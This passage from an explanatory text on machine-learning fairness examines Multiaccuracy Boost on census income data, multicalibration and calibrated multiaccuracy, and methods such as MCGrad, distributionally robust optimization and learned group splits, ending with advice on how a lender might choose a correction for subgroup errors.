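The third experiment used the census income data from the earlier sections to predict who earned more than $50,000. Kim and colleagues removed race and gender, trained a neural network with two hidden layers and corrected it with 50 rounds of trees. The baseline was again a separate network for each group, trained on the audit sample alone. The last column gives about how many errors the correction removed among the 15,060 people in the test.

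| Group | Share | Before | After correction | Separate networks | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 62.9% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 25.3% | 625 |
| White women | 27.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 10.2% | 103 |
| Black men | 4.9% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14 |
| Black women | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 2 |

The correction made no group worse off in this experiment, but white men received 84% of the benefit. They had by far the highest error rate to begin with, and Black women, the group people usually have in mind when they audit for intersectional bias, had the lowest.

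*Retiring Adult* (2021) explains why. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Predicting "below $50,000" for everyone would have been wrong for roughly 12% of Black people and 11% of women. The original network's error rates were only slightly lower, at 10.5% and 9.3%. It looked accurate for these groups because almost all of their members earned less than an arbitrary threshold. With a lower threshold, the method might have found a different group.

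Multiaccuracy Boost searches for large patterns in the errors, regardless of whether the affected group is disadvantaged. An auditor who reports that it "found and corrected a badly served subgroup" should say which one, because readers will otherwise assume it was a minority.

This table also has two clerical errors, neither of which affects the conclusion. The preprint swaps the Black and white shares of the population, giving them as 90.3% and 9.7%, and the published version fixes this. Both versions give the overall error after correction as 14.7%, slightly above the 14.4% that the four groups' rates imply.

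The comparison with separate networks is less impressive than it looks. About 145 of the 3,017 people in the audit sample were Black women, too few to train a neural network well, and the separate networks could not use the original model's training data from 27,145 people. Kim and colleagues did not report results for training the original network longer or on both samples together.

The original network was weak, with an overall error of 19.3%. In mlr-org's tutorial, a random forest of only ten decision trees had an error of 16.2% on the same census data, with race removed but sex kept. Kim and colleagues concede that poor training of their initial models may explain some of the gains, though they doubt it explains all of them.

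The correction lowered the forest's error only from 16.2% to 16.0%. The average residual shrank by about one percentage point for each of the five racial groups in the data, for instance from 6.6 to 5.3 points for white people and from 1.8 to 0.8 for Black people, so most of the bias remained. But the tutorial fitted the correction to the same rows that had trained the forest, and a separate audit sample might well have produced a larger correction.

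## Choosing a stronger or different correction

Multiaccuracy Boost corrects average residuals, but a group's average can be right while the model is wrong at every score it gives that group. Suppose the lender's model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.8, there are as many renters as homeowners, and half of each group gets each score.

| | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters who repay | 70% | 70% | 70% |
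| Homeowners who repay | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Everyone who repays | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Both groups have an average score of 0.7 and a repayment rate of 70%, so the model is multiaccurate for renters and for homeowners. But at a score of 0.8, the residual is +0.1 for renters and −0.1 for homeowners, and at 0.6 the signs reverse. If the lender approves only applicants who score above 0.7, it rejects half the renters, although they repay as often as the renters it approves. Searching the predicted positives and negatives separately, as Multiaccuracy Boost does, doesn't help, because both scores are above 0.5.

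### Multicalibration

Multicalibration rules this out by requiring scores to be right at each level within each group:

|E[f(x) − y | x in S, f(x) = v]| ≤ α for every group S in the class and every score v.

The original definition, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, exempts up to a share α of each group's members, because some scores are too rare to check. It does not multiply the error by the group's share of the population, so a 5% group gets the same tolerance as a 50% group. But it covers only groups that make up at least a minimum share of the population, and it requires more data as that minimum shrinks.

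In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Round the scores to a grid, for example in steps of 0.1.
2. For each group and score level with enough people, compare the average score with the share of people whose label is 1.
3. If the two differ by more than α, shift the scores of everyone in that combination by the difference.
4. Repeat until every combination passes.

In the lender's example, four shifts are enough to move all renters to 0.7 and the homeowners to 0.5 and 0.9. As with Multiaccuracy Boost, the organisation stores the shifts and replays them for new people.

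Shifting the scores in a combination by their average residual d lowers the average squared error there by d², so the algorithm must eventually stop, and the scores become more accurate along the way. The shifts also make the model more complex, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

Reusing the same data can also cause overfitting, because each shift moves people to new score levels, so the data determine which combinations the algorithm tests next. The original paper limits this by adding random noise, a technique from data privacy. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) gives the repeated rounding of scores as another reason useful versions are hard to build.

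*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ examples to reach an error of ε, compared with about 1/ε² for scores that only have to be right overall. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. This error measure weights each group's error by its share of the population. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. With three fixed groups, everyone falls into one of at most eight patterns of membership, and predicting the average outcome for each pattern needs only about 1/ε² examples.

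### Adding overall calibration to multiaccuracy

A less demanding option is to require multiaccuracy along with scores that are correct on average at each score level across the whole population. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two conditions together achieve much more than either does alone. A small example based on the paper's argument uses four equally common kinds of applicant.

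| Applicants | Repaid | Model's score | Simple rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kind 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simple rule is right about three of the four kinds of applicant. The test function c is +1 where the rule predicts repayment and −1 elsewhere. The average of c times the residual is (0 + 0 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, so the model is multiaccurate for this rule. But the repayment rate is one half at both scores, 0 and 1, so no threshold or rescaling of the scores can predict repayment better than a coin flip.

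Casacuberta and colleagues proved that multiaccuracy alone gives no guarantee of this kind unless the best rule in the class is right more than 75% of the time. If that rule has an error rate of e, and the organisation says yes with a probability equal to a multiaccurate score, the organisation's error rate is at most 2e. This limit is 20% when the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, and 50% when it is wrong 25% of the time.

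Calibrating the model in the table replaces every score with 0.5. The average of c times the residual is then −0.25, so a search that previously found nothing now finds a large error.

If the scores are both calibrated and multiaccurate, thresholding them at 0.5 is at least as accurate as the best rule in the class, apart from the tolerances. Calibration means, for example, that 80% of people who score 0.8 have label 1, so the threshold's accuracy is 1/2 plus the average distance of the scores from 1/2. Multiaccuracy requires the scores to match the best rule's correlation with the labels, which is possible only if that average distance is at least the rule's accuracy minus 1/2.

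The guarantee applies to decisions across the whole population. The lender's two-score model meets both conditions because the overall repayment rate matches the score at 0.6 and at 0.8, but both scores are still wrong for renters.

Casacuberta and colleagues say that calibrated multiaccuracy and multiaccuracy need comparable resources. This is true of computing time, but Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) later showed in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that the calibrated version needs more data. The last column below compares the number of examples needed at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

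| Condition | Examples needed grow as | Relative to multiaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Both conditions, randomised scores | 1/ε^2.5 | 10 |
| Both conditions, fixed scores | 1/ε^2.67 | 22 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 100 |

With randomised scores, two applicants with identical records can get different scores, which a lender would find hard to defend. Fixed scores avoid this, but Lu and colleagues' method for producing them can take exponential time.

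### Whether the model needs post-processing at all

All these methods hold back data that could have trained a better model. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether the correction is worth the lost training data. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each from recorded attributes or other descriptions. They gave every method the same total amount of data and varied how much of it went to the correction. On the tabular data, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models.

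Their main measure is the calibration error in the worst group, a smoothed average gap between scores and outcomes. These are the results on a survey of medical expenditure, with the best settings for each algorithm:

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
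| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Multicalibration did not significantly help the models that were already well calibrated. It helped naive Bayes a great deal, but isotonic regression, which rescales scores without changing their order, produced most of the same improvement.

The original algorithm's error is 0.104 in every row, and its accuracy is also the same for every model. The best setting presumably gave all the training data to the correction. If so, the algorithm replaced naive Bayes instead of repairing it.

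Hansen and colleagues conclude that post-processing does not improve simple neural networks on tabular data, but on their own mortgage dataset it lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For neural networks, the setting that was best for that group also lowered overall accuracy by about two points.

On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue slides. Isotonic regression reduced it in four of six, and on online comments it beat the multicalibration algorithms, reaching 0.032 compared with their 0.043.

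### Meta's production models

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite experience at Meta. The method trains boosted trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the ones before, on the features and the model's current score. It repeats this with the new scores until the loss on held-back data stops falling. Because the score is a feature, the trees can find errors that affect only renters with high scores, without anyone having to define the groups.

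On 11 public datasets, MCGrad lowered the worst group's calibration error, measured relative to sampling error, by 56% on average. Isotonic regression lowered it by 10% and the original multicalibration algorithm by 1%. Tax and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues. However, Tax and colleagues corrected a logistic regression, and MCGrad's boosted trees can learn patterns that it cannot represent, so some of the improvement probably came from adding a stronger model.

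That explanation is weaker for Meta's live systems. In 27 online tests, the existing models were already boosted trees with a standard calibration step, and MCGrad did significantly better in 24. On another internal platform, it improved log-loss for 88.7% of 120 models, although a tenth of the models lost at least 2% on a measure of ranking quality. The researchers were testing their own company's method. The production figures are also averages over all users, so they don't show which groups benefited.

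### Was the income model undertrained?

The same doubt applies to the income experiment, where the original network's error of 19.3% was already well above the small random forest's 16.2%. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) reports an error of 18.7% on the same census data for a single logistic regression, a simpler model than the network. A network with two hidden layers can represent anything a logistic regression can, so its higher error suggests that it was poorly trained, though the comparison is approximate because the features and test sets differed.

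The gain from Multiaccuracy Boost would be about two percentage points instead of five if it were measured from the forest's error. Even those two points may reflect how well trees suit this dataset. There is no comparison with the same 50 rounds of trees trained from scratch on all 30,162 people in the training and audit samples.

### Training for the worst-served people

An organisation that controls training can try to protect unnamed groups from the start. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed doing this with distributionally robust optimization in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They were concerned that a badly served minority would stop using a service, leaving even less data about that group for the next round of training.

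In its simplest form, the developer chooses the smallest group size to protect, say 10% of the population, and minimises the average loss of the 10% of people with the highest losses. No group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss, even if the features cannot describe it. Hashimoto and colleagues used a smoother version and proved that it controls the minority's loss over repeated rounds. They also found that minority users were more satisfied with a text-completion system trained this way.

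The method performs badly when labels are wrong or outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 applicants correctly score 0.9, so 50 of them default, each with a log-loss of 2.3. Another 50 applicants score 0.99 but are wrongly labeled 0, each with a log-loss of 4.6. These 100 applicants fill the worst tenth. A subgroup whose members all score 0.60, when only 45% of them repay, has losses of at most 0.92 and gets no weight. Training then focuses on unpredictable defaults and wrong labels, and leaves the subgroup's inflated scores uncorrected.

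The guarantee can also be uninformative. If a classifier misclassifies 10% of people, the worst tenth has an error rate of 100% no matter which people it misclassifies.

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti and colleagues trained the classifier against a second model, the adversary. The adversary uses each person's features and label to assign weights that make the classifier's weighted loss as large as possible, while the classifier learns to reduce that loss. They kept the adversary simple so that it could raise the weight of a region of the data but not single out scattered mislabelled people. They reported better ranking accuracy for the worst-off groups on several datasets.

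Wrong labels that cluster in one region remain a problem. If doctors under-diagnose one kind of patient, the adversary may give those patients extra weight, and the model will learn the under-diagnosis more thoroughly. The adversary also tends to give extra weight to people whose outcomes are hard to predict, even when their scores are right. Cai and colleagues list adversarial reweighting among the methods that offer no guarantee against making some groups worse off.

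### Learning the groups along with the models

Cai and colleagues' own method tries to avoid that harm. A neural network assigns each person to one of K groups on the basis of their features, and each group has its own logistic regression. Training rewards group k for

[R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k)] + (1/K) Σⱼ [R_k(hⱼ) − R_k(h_k)],

where R_k is the error rate in group k, h_k is that group's model and h₀ is a single model for everyone. The first bracket is positive when the group does better with its own model than with the shared one, and the sum is positive when it does better than it would with the other groups' models. A penalty discourages the network from putting nearly everyone in one group.

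The table gives accuracy in per cent with two groups. The recorded attribute was race for income, sex for credit risk and age for bank marketing.

| Task | One model | Split by recorded attribute | Split by clustering | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.3 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Credit risk | 70.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Bank marketing | 88.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 90.2 |

In all three tasks, splitting by the recorded attribute did worse than using one model, so knowing people's race or sex would not by itself have improved the predictions. The learned split did best, but it also used a neural network, while the single model was only a logistic regression. With four learned groups, accuracy on income fell to 81.0%, slightly below the single model's.

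The no-harm guarantee covers only the groups that the network learns, so accuracy for Black women could fall even while it improves for both learned groups. Cai and colleagues proved that their method can match a split by the sensitive attribute, but only if the features determine that attribute.

### Choosing a remedy

Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression or another standard calibration method first, because it is quick and has no settings to tune. These methods correct scores that are wrong in the same way for everyone. They give applicants with the same score the same correction, so an error confined to recent arrivals in the South area needs a method that uses the features.

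An organisation that controls the model should retrain it with the audit sample included and compare the result with a post-processed version on the same held-out test cases. Retraining left fewer errors than Multiaccuracy Boost on the balanced portraits. Post-processing makes more sense when another company owns the model or the audit sample is too small for retraining to work well.

The choice of correction depends on how the organisation uses the scores and how much data it has. A lender that sets interest rates by score needs the scores to be accurate at every level within each group, which favours multicalibration if it has enough data. For a single yes/no threshold at 0.5, multiaccuracy with overall calibration may be enough. With only a few thousand examples, correcting the average residual of one confirmed group is safer than attempting a stronger correction.

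The lender should collect more data first when the group is too small to correct reliably. With the same spread of residuals as before, an average measured on 50 loans has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so subtracting nine points could easily make the scores worse. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 750 loans from that group. To see whether more loans would also improve the model, the lender can train it on half of the group's existing loans and then on all of them. If the error barely changes, more loans will probably not help, and the lender should look for other information about the borrowers, such as their rent payments.

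Sometimes it is best not to use the model for the group. In the earlier example, correcting the worst cell's scores led the lender to reject everyone in it, because the model's scores did not separate those who would repay from those who would not. Another reason not to use the model is a label that misrepresents the group, as medical costs misrepresented illness, because every correction in this section would fit the scores to the wrong target.

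The lender could send these applications to a loan officer if it can recognise the group from recorded features when someone applies. It should then check the officer's decisions against repayments in the same way, since people may judge the group no better than the model did. Manual review also delays everyone who fits the description, including people outside the group the lender wanted to protect.
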